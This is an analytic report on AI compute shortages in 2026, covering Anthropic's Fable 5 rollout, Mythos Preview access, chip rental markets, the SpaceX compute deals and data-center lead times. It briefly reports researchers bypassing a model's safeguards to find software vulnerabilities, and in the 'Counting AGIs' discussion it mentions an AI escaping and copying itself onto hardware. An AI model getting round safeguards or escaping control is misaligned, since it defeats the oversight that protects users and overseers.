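Fable 5 comes closest to a direct test, because Anthropic released a much more capable model to the general public on a known date and warned that capacity might be a problem. The rollout was messy, and the US government was the obstacle for almost three weeks of it.

| Date in 2026 | Access to Fable 5 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch. Customers who pay by use get full access. Subscribers can use it at no extra cost, but only until June 22 | Uncertain demand and capacity |
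| June 12 | Anthropic suspends the model for everyone | US export controls |
| July 1 | The model returns. Subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it through July 7 | End of the export controls; limited capacity |
| July 7 to 19 | Anthropic extends the offer to July 12 and then to July 19 | Uncertain capacity; a new rival model |
| July 20 | Fable 5 becomes a standard part of the more expensive plans. Subscribers on cheaper plans pay by use | Stated reason: more capacity. Probable reason: competition |

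According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. The government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The shutdown lasted for 19 of the 41 days between the launch and the permanent arrangement, and those 19 days are not evidence about capacity.

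The suspension may still have affected the shortage. It gave Anthropic 19 days to add chips, but a fleet growing at the worldwide rate of 3.4-fold a year expands by only about 7% in that time. It also left customers impatient to try a model that had been on sale for only three days. When the model returned, its place in the subscription plans had an expiry date. Noqta, a technology site, listed the successive extensions, each of which gave subscribers a new deadline. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that people were losing sleep to get as much as they could out of the model before they lost it. Anthropic's own deadlines therefore created some of the demand in early July.

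Anthropic planned to limit subscribers' access to Fable 5 before it saw any demand. Its launch announcement said that it would remove the model from the plans on June 23, extend the period "if capacity allows", and make the model a standard part of the plans once it had enough chips. The limits therefore show that the company expected a shortage of capacity, but not that demand exceeded its forecast. Anthropic's explanation in July is better evidence of that. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) summarized the company as saying that interest was much higher than it had anticipated, which made it hard to predict how much computing power the model would need, and that it widened access as more capacity came online. This is close to a direct statement of premise 2. However, any company would like its customers to believe that a new product was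 unexpectedly popular, and Anthropic gave no numbers.

### Which customers went short

Except during the suspension, customers who paid by use could buy as much of Fable 5 as they wanted from the first day, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The special limits on Fable 5 applied to subscribers, who pay a flat monthly fee. An extra token costs subscribers nothing until they reach their limit, so they want far more tokens than they would at the full price.

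Anthropic seems to have had enough chips for everyone willing to pay $50 per million tokens. Many more people would use the same model at no extra charge, and Anthropic didn't have enough chips to offer it to millions of people on those terms, or it didn't want to give up the revenue. The word "capacity" in Anthropic's announcements covers both problems, and an outsider can't tell how much of each there was.

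The terms set on July 20 suggest the same thing. Fable 5 became a standard part of the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, and of the premium version of Team, a plan for small organizations. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by use. At the list price, $100 would buy 2 million output tokens if none of it were spent on input. In practice it buys fewer, because agents read a lot of input. The Decoder, in *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, expected the credit to run out quickly.

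On the plans that kept Fable 5, the weekly allowance for the model shrank by a third when it became permanent on July 20. Anthropic had temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, and subscribers could spend half of the total on Fable 5. If the normal weekly limit is 100 units, they had 75 units for Fable 5 before July 20 and 50 afterward.

Anthropic had planned to remove the model from its subscription plans and bring it back when it had the chips. The Decoder and Willison thought Anthropic changed its mind because of competition. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed about as well at a third of the cost, and Willison asked why anyone would pay $200 a month for a plan that left out Anthropic's best model. He also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up chips.

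If competition was the deciding factor, July 20 is weak evidence of when enough chips arrived. Anthropic could have found the capacity earlier by making some sacrifices, and it made them once holding back became the worse option. On that reading, a capacity lag is partly a company's choice, and a company with no close rivals would have been under less pressure to end it.

### Revenue after the launch

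Anthropic's accounts don't show that Fable 5 pushed demand far above the forecast. In the third quarter, the first full quarter with the model on sale, revenue grew by 47% from the quarter before, less than the 78% a quarter implied by the tenfold plan. Fable 5 was the largest improvement Anthropic had ever offered the public, yet revenue had grown much faster than planned in the winter, when the models were improving in ordinary steps.

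A shortage of chips could explain the slowdown, but Anthropic's spending on computing power rose by 77% in the same quarter. Some of that went on research, and some reflected the high price of short-term contracts, so the capacity available to customers grew by less than 77%. For a chip shortage alone to explain the slowdown, that capacity would have to have grown by only about 47%. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that some of the demand for models of this quality probably went to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

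This evidence is the hardest to reconcile with premise 2, and it comes from audited-style filings, whereas most of the supporting evidence comes from announcements. It doesn't refute the premise, because many subscribers wanted more of the model than they got, and revenue doesn't include that unmet demand. But that quarter doesn't support the stronger claim that a much better model reliably causes a surge in paying demand.

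The timing suggests that the shortage in June also happened because the fleet was already too small when Fable 5 arrived. Demand had exceeded the plan by a factor of about 1.7 in the winter, and most of the replacement capacity was still months away, so even a model that attracted the expected number of users would have been hard to serve.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April to about 50 organizations, in a program called Project Glasswing that was meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers got hold of similar models. Anthropic said it restricted access for safety reasons, but others suspected that it couldn't run the model for more people.

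The suspicion affected policy at the end of April, when the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give around 70 more organizations access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse, and also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the model down for the government, whose users included the National Security Agency. David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, was among the officials who believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which relied on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

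On May 1, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". Five days later, Amodei told the developers' conference that the company had had difficulties with compute.

The two statements can both be true, because 120 organizations are very few. If each had spent $1 million a month on Mythos Preview, a lot even for a large company, together they would have spent $1.4 billion a year, about 5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in April. Revenue is only a rough guide to chip use, and hunting for vulnerabilities in large programs takes many tokens. But a company adding billions of dollars of annualized revenue every month could probably have served 70 more customers. The spokesperson's denial that chips stood in the way of this expansion is therefore believable.

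Releasing such an expensive model to everyone would have required more computing capacity. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was considering raising money at a valuation of $900 billion, partly to pay for the infrastructure to run Mythos at scale. When Anthropic released a cheaper model of the same class in June, it was still unwilling to promise subscribers more than two weeks of access.

Amodei has kept to the safety explanation. He told Chang that withholding the model had hurt Anthropic commercially, and in October he said the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). There is good evidence that the safety work was real. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against misuse.

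If the four months ended with the launch of Fable 5, they began in early February, in the middle of the quarter in which Anthropic's revenue tripled. Releasing an unusually expensive model to the public then would have made the shortage much worse, so waiting was convenient even if safety was the real motive. The delay also gave Anthropic time to reduce the model's serving cost and look for more chips. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, so nobody knows how large the demand would have been, and the episode can't confirm or refute premise 2.

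### How far ahead of the trend?

Mythos Preview looks like a real capability jump in at least one field, computer security. Amodei said in May that an earlier model had found roughly 20 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox three months before, and that Mythos had found almost 300 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). He gave Chang the exact number for Mythos, 271. The count also depends on how long people let a model search, so the fourteenfold rise doesn't measure how much the models' ability improved.

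The evidence for Fable 5 covers more kinds of work but comes mostly from Anthropic and its customers. Stripe, a payments company, reported that the model converted a program of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months. In a blind comparison, Anthropic's biologists preferred research hypotheses from Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. Companies pick such examples because they are impressive, but these still show a large gain for ordinary customers, who had been using Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected the new model to be comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, which some organizations already had, so most of the advance at the frontier came in April, before the public saw it in June.

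Time is a more useful measure than any of these scores. Amodei guessed in May that other leading developers were one to three months behind Anthropic, and Chinese developers six to twelve months. Lichtenberg added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on the market, had done almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of carrying out a complete cyberattack. By July 12, about three months after Mythos Preview came out, Willison (2026) considered GPT-5.6 Sol clearly in the same class as Fable and Mythos. A lead over rivals gives only a rough sense of the lead over the trend, since the whole industry could speed up together.

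A lead in months can be turned into a rough figure for excess demand. Suppose that demand normally grows tenfold a year and that better models cause all of this growth. A model that arrives m months ahead of the trend then raises demand above the forecast by a factor of

J = 10^(m/12).

A model that arrives one month ahead of the trend multiplies demand by 1.2, three months ahead by 1.8, six months by 3.2, and a year by 10. These figures are probably too high, because new products and slow adoption also drive growth. The formula also implies that if the company had bought enough capacity for the trend, and demand stayed level after the jump, its existing plan would catch up without emergency purchases in as many months as the model was early, so a model that came three months early would cause a shortage of about three months.

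By this measure, Mythos and Fable were modest jumps. They were big enough to cause a shortage in a fleet with no spare capacity, but the surge of early 2026, a factor of 1.7, was about as large and happened without a jump in capability.

### Launches with less rationing

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most useful comparison because it offered about the same quality as Fable 5 only a month or so later. Willison thought OpenAI appeared confident about serving it, while Anthropic kept postponing its decision. OpenAI had begun the year with more computing power than Anthropic, and if Sol's lower price reflected a lower serving cost, each chip could also support more copies. Apparently, a company with more computing power and a cheaper model can launch at this level of quality without much trouble. However, Sol was less of a surprise than Mythos, because customers already had Fable 5 and OpenAI had been able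 to see from Anthropic's experience how much demand there was.

Anthropic's own next launches went more smoothly too. When it released Fable 5.2 in November, it gave subscribers on eligible plans extra use of the model for a limited time, the opposite of what it had done in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* sets out the permanent terms, which have not changed since July. Subscribers on the expensive plans can spend half of their weekly allowance on Fable models, which use it up faster than other models, and Pro subscribers pay by use. Anthropic had spent heavily on short-term computing power in the meantime, and Fable 5.2 costs less than Fable 5 did. But the remaining limits have lasted through two further versions of the model, so they look more like a pricing decision than a shortage.

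Other companies turned away new customers. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, paused sign-ups for its programming assistant Copilot, and the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers for a time. A pause protects the service for existing customers, whereas lower rate limits spread the shortage over everyone. Copilot runs largely on other developers' models, so its pause shows that companies without their own frontier model can run into limits too.

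### Reading a handful of launches

There are very few cases from 2026 to support a general rule, and the best documented ones come from one company, Anthropic. It started the year with the smallest computing fleet of the three leading developers and had the fastest growth anyone had seen, so it was unusually likely to run short whatever it launched. The news also covers shortages more than launches that go well, so a list of cases compiled from news reports will overrepresent shortages.

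In nearly all of the 2026 cases, the effects of limited capacity are hard to separate from those of price, safety concerns and publicity. Anthropic charged businesses for Fable 5 but let subscribers use it up to a limit at no extra charge. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public for safety reasons, but it would also have struggled to serve the model during those months. Weeks of headlines about a model too dangerous to release probably increased curiosity about Fable 5, and some people who rushed to try it may have had no lasting use for it.

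Only the companies have the data that could separate these influences. A developer knows how many tokens it expected customers to request from a new model and how many they requested each hour, including the requests it turned away. Comparing the two figures for a launch at a constant price, without deadlines or suspensions, would settle most of the argument about premise 2, but it wouldn't necessarily make the next forecast easier. On November 19, after a year of making such forecasts, Amodei told the television channel CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much computing power Anthropic would need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

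Competition limited the excess demand in all of these cases. Rivals matched Mythos and Fable within about three months, so customers who couldn't get enough of one model could soon buy something similar from another company with its own chips. If a developer were a year ahead instead, the formula above would put demand at up to ten times the forecast, far beyond anything that happened in 2026, and all of it would fall on a single fleet of chips.

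## How quickly can existing chips be moved to a new model?

Premise 3 is that developers can't free existing chips from other uses fast enough to close the gap after a capability jump. It looks the most doubtful of the five premises, because most of the world's AI chips aren't running the best model at any given moment. In rough order from fastest to slowest, a developer can put the new model on chips that served the old one, close other products, take chips from research, rent chips from other companies, or outbid the current users of chips.

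### Chips that served the old model

Switching a group of chips to a different model takes minutes. The operator stops sending them new requests, lets the running ones finish and copies the new weights into memory. Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch's worked example, has 500 gigabytes of weights, which load in under a minute at 10 gigabytes a second. Tuning the software to run a new model efficiently takes far longer, but the developer can do that before launch.

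Customers who switch to a new model free the chips they were using on the old one, and those chips can serve part of the new demand. But they may produce fewer tokens with the new model. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview cost five times as much per output token as Claude Opus 4.6. If serving costs rose as much as prices, chips that generated five million tokens with Opus 4.6 would generate one million with Mythos Preview. With Fable 5, at twice the price of Opus 4.6, they would generate 2.5 million. The existing chips would then fall short even if every customer switched and demand for tokens didn't grow.

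Many customers won't switch right away. A business that has built and tested its software around one model may find that a better one behaves differently in ways that matter. Developers usually give long notice before retiring a model, because withdrawing it overnight would break their customers' products. Cheap older models are also good enough for a lot of simple work, and moving that work to an expensive model would waste chips.

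Memory is a harder limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them has 640. Kimi K2.6 fits with 140 gigabytes to spare, which is room for 500 copies at Epoch's figure of 280 megabytes per copy. A model ten times as large needs at least 63 H100s, or eight servers, just to hold its weights. Those servers have to exchange intermediate results for every token over connections much slower than the ones inside a server. Nvidia's newer B200 chip has 192 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 B200s has almost 14,000 gigabytes and links all its chips directly.

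Old chips can still run a very large model, but less efficiently. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a spring 2026 report on the GPU rental market, large models often run best on the newest racks, while H100s can still be the best value for training. A developer with both can therefore reassign them, using the racks to serve customers and the H100s for research.

The investor Tunguz (2026) inferred from rental prices that customers prefer chips with large memory. Between early March and late April, the premium for a B200 over the older H200 rose from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour. The B200 also calculates faster, so memory may not fully explain the increase.

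### Closing other products

OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app, in 2026. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, and SemiAnalysis counted image and video generation among the main causes of the surge in demand for computing power early that year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in the spring that the company was making "some very tough trades" about what not to do because it lacked computing power. The shortage may not fully explain Sora's closure, which could also have had commercial reasons.

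Closing a product frees its chips immediately, without any new deliveries, but the gain is limited to the chips that product was using. According to Epoch, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s for inference at the end of 2025. If Sora had used a tenth of them (an illustrative guess), closing it would have left 11% more for everything else, as much as a fleet growing at the worldwide rate adds in a month.

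When rents for chips are high enough, the owner of a weaker AI product has a reason to shrink it and rent the freed chips to a competitor. SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in January 2026. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue by renting computing power to those two companies. Musk had by then sidelined Grok Imagine, which generates images and video, and warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting chips.

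### Taking chips from research

The largest reserve inside a company is the computing power it uses for research. In Amodei's simplified example, this was half the total. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, with more than half going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

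Suppose that a share s of the fleet serves customers and the rest does research. If demand rises by a factor of J and the developer meets all of it with research chips, research shrinks by a fraction

s(J − 1)/(1 − s).

The reserve runs out when J reaches 1/s. The table applies this to an evenly split fleet and to one that uses 30% of its chips to serve customers, which is close to Anthropic's split. The increases in demand come from the earlier formula for a model that arrives ahead of the trend.

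| How early the model arrives | Increase in demand | Research lost, evenly split fleet | Research lost, 30% for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2-fold | 20% | 9% |
| Three months | 1.8-fold | 80% | 34% |
| Six months | 3.2-fold | All, and a shortage remains | 94% |
| One year | 10-fold | All, and a shortage remains | All, and a shortage remains |

A research-heavy company can absorb a fairly large surprise this way, but not a model that comes a year early. Even if it stopped all research, a company that started with 30% of its chips serving customers would meet only a third of the demand.

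Anthropic's conduct in early 2026 suggests that developers are reluctant to use this reserve. Demand at the end of March was about 1.7 times what the company had planned for, and by the formula it could have covered the difference by giving up roughly 30% of its research. It may have moved some chips, but it still spent most of its computing budget on research over the half-year while limiting what customers could use. "Cannot" is too strong a word for premise 3, because Anthropic could have moved more chips and preferred not to.

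Its reasons were sensible, since its rivals were only a few months behind and subscribers on a flat fee pay nothing extra for extra tokens. Customers who pay by use, however, pay more when they use more tokens. Anthropic's revenue for the half-year was about $16 billion and the computing power that served customers cost less than $3 billion, so each dollar spent on it brought in more than $5 on average. A company would probably take chips from research before turning such customers away.

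Moving chips to a new model needn't take long. A developer can postpone small experiments and pause a large training run, which saves its progress at intervals and can be resumed later. But a large run usually needs its whole cluster at once, and each week of interruption delays the next model by about a week.

Some of these chips may already be running the new model. A developer can use copies of the model internally as programmers and researchers, and its accounts may list the chips that run them under research. Customers could then face a shortage while many copies were running inside the company.

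### The Colossus 1 deal

Anthropic agreed on May 6 to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis. It was to get more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip, "within the month", according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

Epoch estimated Anthropic's fleet at 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Counting each new GPU as one H100, the deal added about 18%, equal to seven weeks of growth at the worldwide rate. But Anthropic said the new capacity would directly help its Pro and Max subscribers. If 30% of the earlier fleet and all the new chips served customers, the capacity available to them rose by about 60%, almost enough to cover the shortfall at the end of March. The real gain was probably smaller, because the fleet had grown since December.

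On the day of the announcement, Anthropic raised some limits for Claude Code users and let pay-by-use customers send far more requests to its Opus models. Most of the new chips can't have been running yet, so Anthropic presumably already had some spare capacity, either from other recent deals, which it also credited for the increases, or from chips it had been holding in reserve. A developer that knows more capacity is coming can keep a smaller reserve, so signing a contract can slightly ease a shortage before the chips arrive.

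In the same announcement, Anthropic listed its agreements for new capacity, which are much larger but will take longer to deliver. Amazon was to supply up to 5 gigawatts, nearly 1 gigawatt of it by the end of 2026. Another 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom would begin to arrive in 2027. Anthropic also listed, without dates, $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud and $50 billion of American data centers with Fluidstack. The Amazon capacity due by the end of 2026 is more than three times the size of Colossus 1, but Anthropic might have to wait almost eight months for all of it.

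Colossus 1 was available partly because its owner, SpaceX, had trouble using it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Such problems do the most harm in training, where thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Inference can easily be divided among separate groups of chips, with fast links needed only within each group. Another company can therefore run inference well in a data center that its owner found poorly suited to training.

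A developer can't count on a competitor having a data center to spare. But according to Verdict, SpaceX expanded the deal later in May beyond its problem site to include part of Colossus II, where it was training its own Grok 5.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the enlarged deal cost $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the capacity. SpaceX's June prospectus put the total at about 325,000 GPUs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). That is roughly $5.30 per GPU-hour, more than twice what companies were paying in March to rent H100s for a year, although some of SpaceX's chips are newer and worth more.

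By October the companies had enlarged the deal again. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX finished delivery in December. So the first block of chips took weeks to deliver, and reaching two and a half times the June payment would take about six months more.

Musk said in May that the deal was a 180-day lease and that SpaceX had asked for it to be that short. A short lease lets an owner raise the price sooner. Under the June terms, either side could have given 90 days' notice after the first three months. The October terms delayed that option until early 2027.

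SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could "easily" move the capacity to other customers if Anthropic left. It had a legal motive to say so, since it was arguing that it didn't have to publish the contracts because its business didn't depend on Anthropic. But it did find other customers, including the AI developer Reflection AI, which agreed that month to pay it $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Each such deal leaves fewer chips for the next developer that needs them quickly.

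### Software, security and location

Anthropic could use Colossus quickly because it already ran Claude on Nvidia's chips. It also uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD, and has built software that decides which chips run which work. That software took years of heavy investment, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, which Forlini examined. A developer that has written its programs for only one kind of chip would have to adapt and test them before using another, so spare chips of the wrong kind would be of little use to it in the first weeks.

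At Anthropic, at least, this work doesn't delay a new model for long. Mythos Preview was available through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic, so Anthropic had evidently prepared it for more than one kind of chip before most customers could use it.

Security can rule out chips that would otherwise be suitable. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a developer has to trust the building, staff and network wherever the model runs. Anthropic has said that it chooses democratic countries with suitable laws and a secure supply chain when it adds capacity. Some customers, such as banks, hospitals and governments, also need their data to stay in a particular region. Unused chips in Memphis can't serve a European bank that has to keep its data in Europe.

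These rules evidently didn't delay the SpaceX deal for long, even though SpaceX develops a competing model, but they might cause longer delays for a more dangerous model. A government that regarded the weights as a military secret could forbid the developer to put them on rented machines. The developer could then use far fewer chips than are available to rent.

### Contracts and rental prices

A developer that wants chips another company is renting has to wait for the contract to end or pay that company to end it early. SemiAnalysis described some rentals of under three months, many contracts of between three months and three years, and very large deals of four or five years, in which AI developers reserve 50 or 100 megawatts at a time. As supply tightened, owners asked for longer terms and bigger prepayments. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, raised its minimum term from one year to three.

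If contracts last L years and their end dates are evenly spread, a fraction m/(12L) of the chips becomes available within m months. Within three months, that is 25% of the chips on one-year contracts, 8% on three-year contracts and 5% on five-year contracts.

Even those chips may never reach the market. SemiAnalysis found in the spring that AI developers were renewing their contracts for older chips, and that short-term renters were keeping theirs despite the price rises. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had nothing left. Customers had already booked everything due to come into service until August or September. But some renters were subletting parts of their clusters, and many more chips would probably change hands this way if someone offered enough money.

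Several indexes track rental prices, and they measure different things. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year H100 contracts. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, publishes the prices that Tunguz used. 정 (2026) reported Ornn's September figures in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared transaction prices with advertised prices for October. The November figure comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

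| Date | Chip | Price per GPU-hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | $2.31 | Ornn index |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | $4.95 | Ornn index |
| Early September 2026 | H100 | $3.28 | Ornn index |
| Early September 2026 | B200 | $6.75 | Ornn index |
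| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Transactions with specialist AI cloud companies |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| Late November 2026 | B200 | $9.52 | Implied rental price |

The price of a B200 roughly quadrupled between March and November, if the November figure is comparable with Ornn's. The H100's price rose much less, and its two October figures differ by more than a quarter solely because they use different measures. The H100's price is also volatile, having risen from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month on Ornn's index.

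Advertised prices show a similar split over a longer period. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and older chips got cheaper. The cloud company Nebius raised its prices for every recent Nvidia chip on October 1, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The increase was 17% for the H100 and 21% for the B300, the newest chip on its list.

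The chips best suited to a large new model have risen most in price. Higher prices don't add chips in the short run, but they do determine who gets them. People who try to predict how many copies of a model could run disagree about how many chips one developer could get by outbidding others.

### Could one developer outbid everyone?

*Counting AGIs* estimates how many human-level AI systems could run at first by assuming that the developer has about as much computing power for running them as it used for training. Its authors considered larger amounts but rejected them. They expected fierce competition for chips to keep other companies' hardware out of the developer's reach, and they thought a government with such a system would probably confine it to machines inside its own project.

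Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments. Suppose company A has an AI that can do any remote job as well as a highly skilled person, and nobody else has one. A cloud company's chips are then worth more to A than to any other customer, so A can outbid the others, earn money with the chips, and rent more until its AI runs on most of the world's hardware. If company B has such an AI too, A and B bid against each other, but the chips run human-level AI whoever wins. Byrnes therefore thought that the whole world's computing power was the relevant quantity for most purposes. He added that thieves could leak the weights, or the AI could escape and copy itself, and then nobody would need to rent anything.

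Another commenter, ryan_b, replied that all this would take too long to affect the initial number, because Company A earns revenue only when ordinary customers buy from it, and cloud companies can't hand over chips they have promised to others. Ryan_b expected A to get a small fraction of the world's chips in its first round of purchases, but noted that even this could enormously increase the AI population. One of the post's authors agreed about the contracts and said it wasn't obvious how fast A's share would grow.

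Byrnes accepted that there would be such a period but doubted that anything in it would change what came afterward. The authors thought it might last a long time, because a technical plateau, a government pause or a war over Taiwan could halt AI progress at about the human level. Byrnes argued that most of these events would delay a better AI but wouldn't stop the existing one from spreading to existing chips, and he seems to be right about that.

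The events of 2026 mostly support Byrnes's account of the incentives. Anthropic earned more than $5 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing power to serve customers, so it could pay far above the usual rent and still profit. It did pay SpaceX a high price. The paper's point about competition looks weaker now, because SpaceX was a direct competitor and Musk still concluded that renting out its chips might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities.

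Ryan_b was closer to right about the speed. The 325,000 GPUs in the June version of the SpaceX deal, counted as H100s, are about 2% of the 16 million that Epoch estimated were operating at the end of 2025. Probably the most prominent transfer of the year, it took about two months. However, no developer has been in company A's position. Rivals matched Anthropic's best model within about three months and were bidding for the same chips. As Patel argued, slow customers would also matter less to a developer whose AI could do profitable work without them, although the developer would still have to get the chips.

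By a rough calculation, contracts alone would hold company A to about 12% of the world's AI chips after three months, even on generous assumptions. At the end of 2025, users other than the five best-equipped developers had more than 8 million H100-equivalents. If all of those chips were on three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, about 670,000 would come free in three months. If A started with Anthropic's fleet and won every one of them, it would have 56% more computing power. If it used all the new chips for customers, it could serve nearly three times as much demand as before, enough for a model that arrived about five months early. Many of the 8 million chips belong to companies that never rent them out, so A would get fewer unless it paid tenants to leave.

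## How long does it take to add new chips and data centers?

The chips that Anthropic rented from SpaceX in 2026 already existed, so renting them raised Anthropic's capacity but not the world's. To raise the world's capacity, factories have to make more chips, and builders have to put up data centers and find electricity for them. Premise 4, that this takes many months, is true of new orders. But companies also placed enormous orders over the past two years, and those chips keep arriving whether or not anyone reacts to a new model.

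### From a blank wafer to a running server

According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, manufacturers first fabricate chips, then package them, build them into devices, put the devices into servers, and put the servers into racks.

TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the calculating, on slices of silicon called wafers. As a rule of thumb, an advanced wafer takes about three months to process. Meanwhile, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the dies. TSMC then joins the dies and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Nearly all high-end AI chips go through TSMC's version, CoWoS.

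In the methodology for its data on chip components, Epoch AI assumes that a finished chip ships about 10 weeks after its wafer is completed, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and more testing take about eight weeks. The memory has to be on hand when packaging begins.

So a chip needs about 23 weeks in total if it never waits for a machine or a part. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a similar lead time, roughly half a year, for buying tens of thousands of chips.

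The next wait is for servers. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, quoted a reseller who said Dell and MSI were giving lead times of 12 to 16 weeks. Supermicro, which had taken the risk of buying stock in advance, could ship some models in about two weeks. An employee of another reseller put the wait for ordinary businesses at 8 to 12 months. These figures partly overlap with the 23 weeks, because part of the wait for a server may be the wait for its chips.

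Large cloud companies took about a month to bring Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, into production, half as long as its predecessor took (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). A company with an empty building that already had power and cooling could therefore go from order to running servers in about seven to nine months, if the factories had room for its order.

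### Buildings and electricity

Most companies don't have such a building to spare. Putting up the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). Getting electricity to it takes longer. Lovely cites the property company JLL's national average of four years, and an industry report that describes power delivery as a bigger bottleneck than construction. A developer can build its own power plant, but Epoch AI allows two to three years for a very large one.

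Companies can work on the chips, the building and the power supply at the same time, so the slowest of them decides when installation can start:

T = max(C, B, P) + I.

The time it takes to add computing capacity depends on how long it takes to receive the servers, build the data center, get power, and install everything. Receiving the servers three months sooner doesn't help a site that is still waiting for electricity.

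| Stage | Usual time in late 2026 | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Making the logic wafer | About 3 months | A place in TSMC's schedule |
| High-bandwidth memory | Needed 8 to 16 weeks before the chip ships | A place in the memory makers' schedules |
| Packaging, assembly and testing | About 8 weeks | Logic dies and memory |
| Building servers | 2 to 16 weeks, longer for small buyers | Finished chips |
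| Installing servers in a ready building | 1 to 2 months | Servers, power and cooling |
| Data center shell | 18 to 24 months | Land and permits |
| Fitting out a finished shell | About 5 months | The roof |
| Grid connection | 4 years on average in the US | The local utility |
| Very large power plant | 2 to 3 years | Permits and equipment |

When Epoch AI estimates a data center's opening date from satellite images, it allows five months by default for fitting out the interior, racks and network. It pushes the date back if the images show no cooling or power equipment by then.

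### How fast builders have been

xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days. It had heard that the job would take 24 months, according to a presentation by the investment firm BOND.

xAI saved most of the time by not constructing a building. It moved into a former Electrolux factory with 750,000 square feet of floor space. It brought in gas turbines to generate electricity on site instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The company also ran the project itself, after trying to get the capacity from Oracle's cloud, and said it had removed every step it thought unnecessary.

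Making an H100 takes longer than the 122 days xAI spent building the site, so the factories had probably started on most of the chips before construction began. The record therefore shows how fast a company built a data center when its chips were already on the way. The next stage was slower. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100s to early September 2024 and the second 100,000 to mid-February 2025, five and a half months later.

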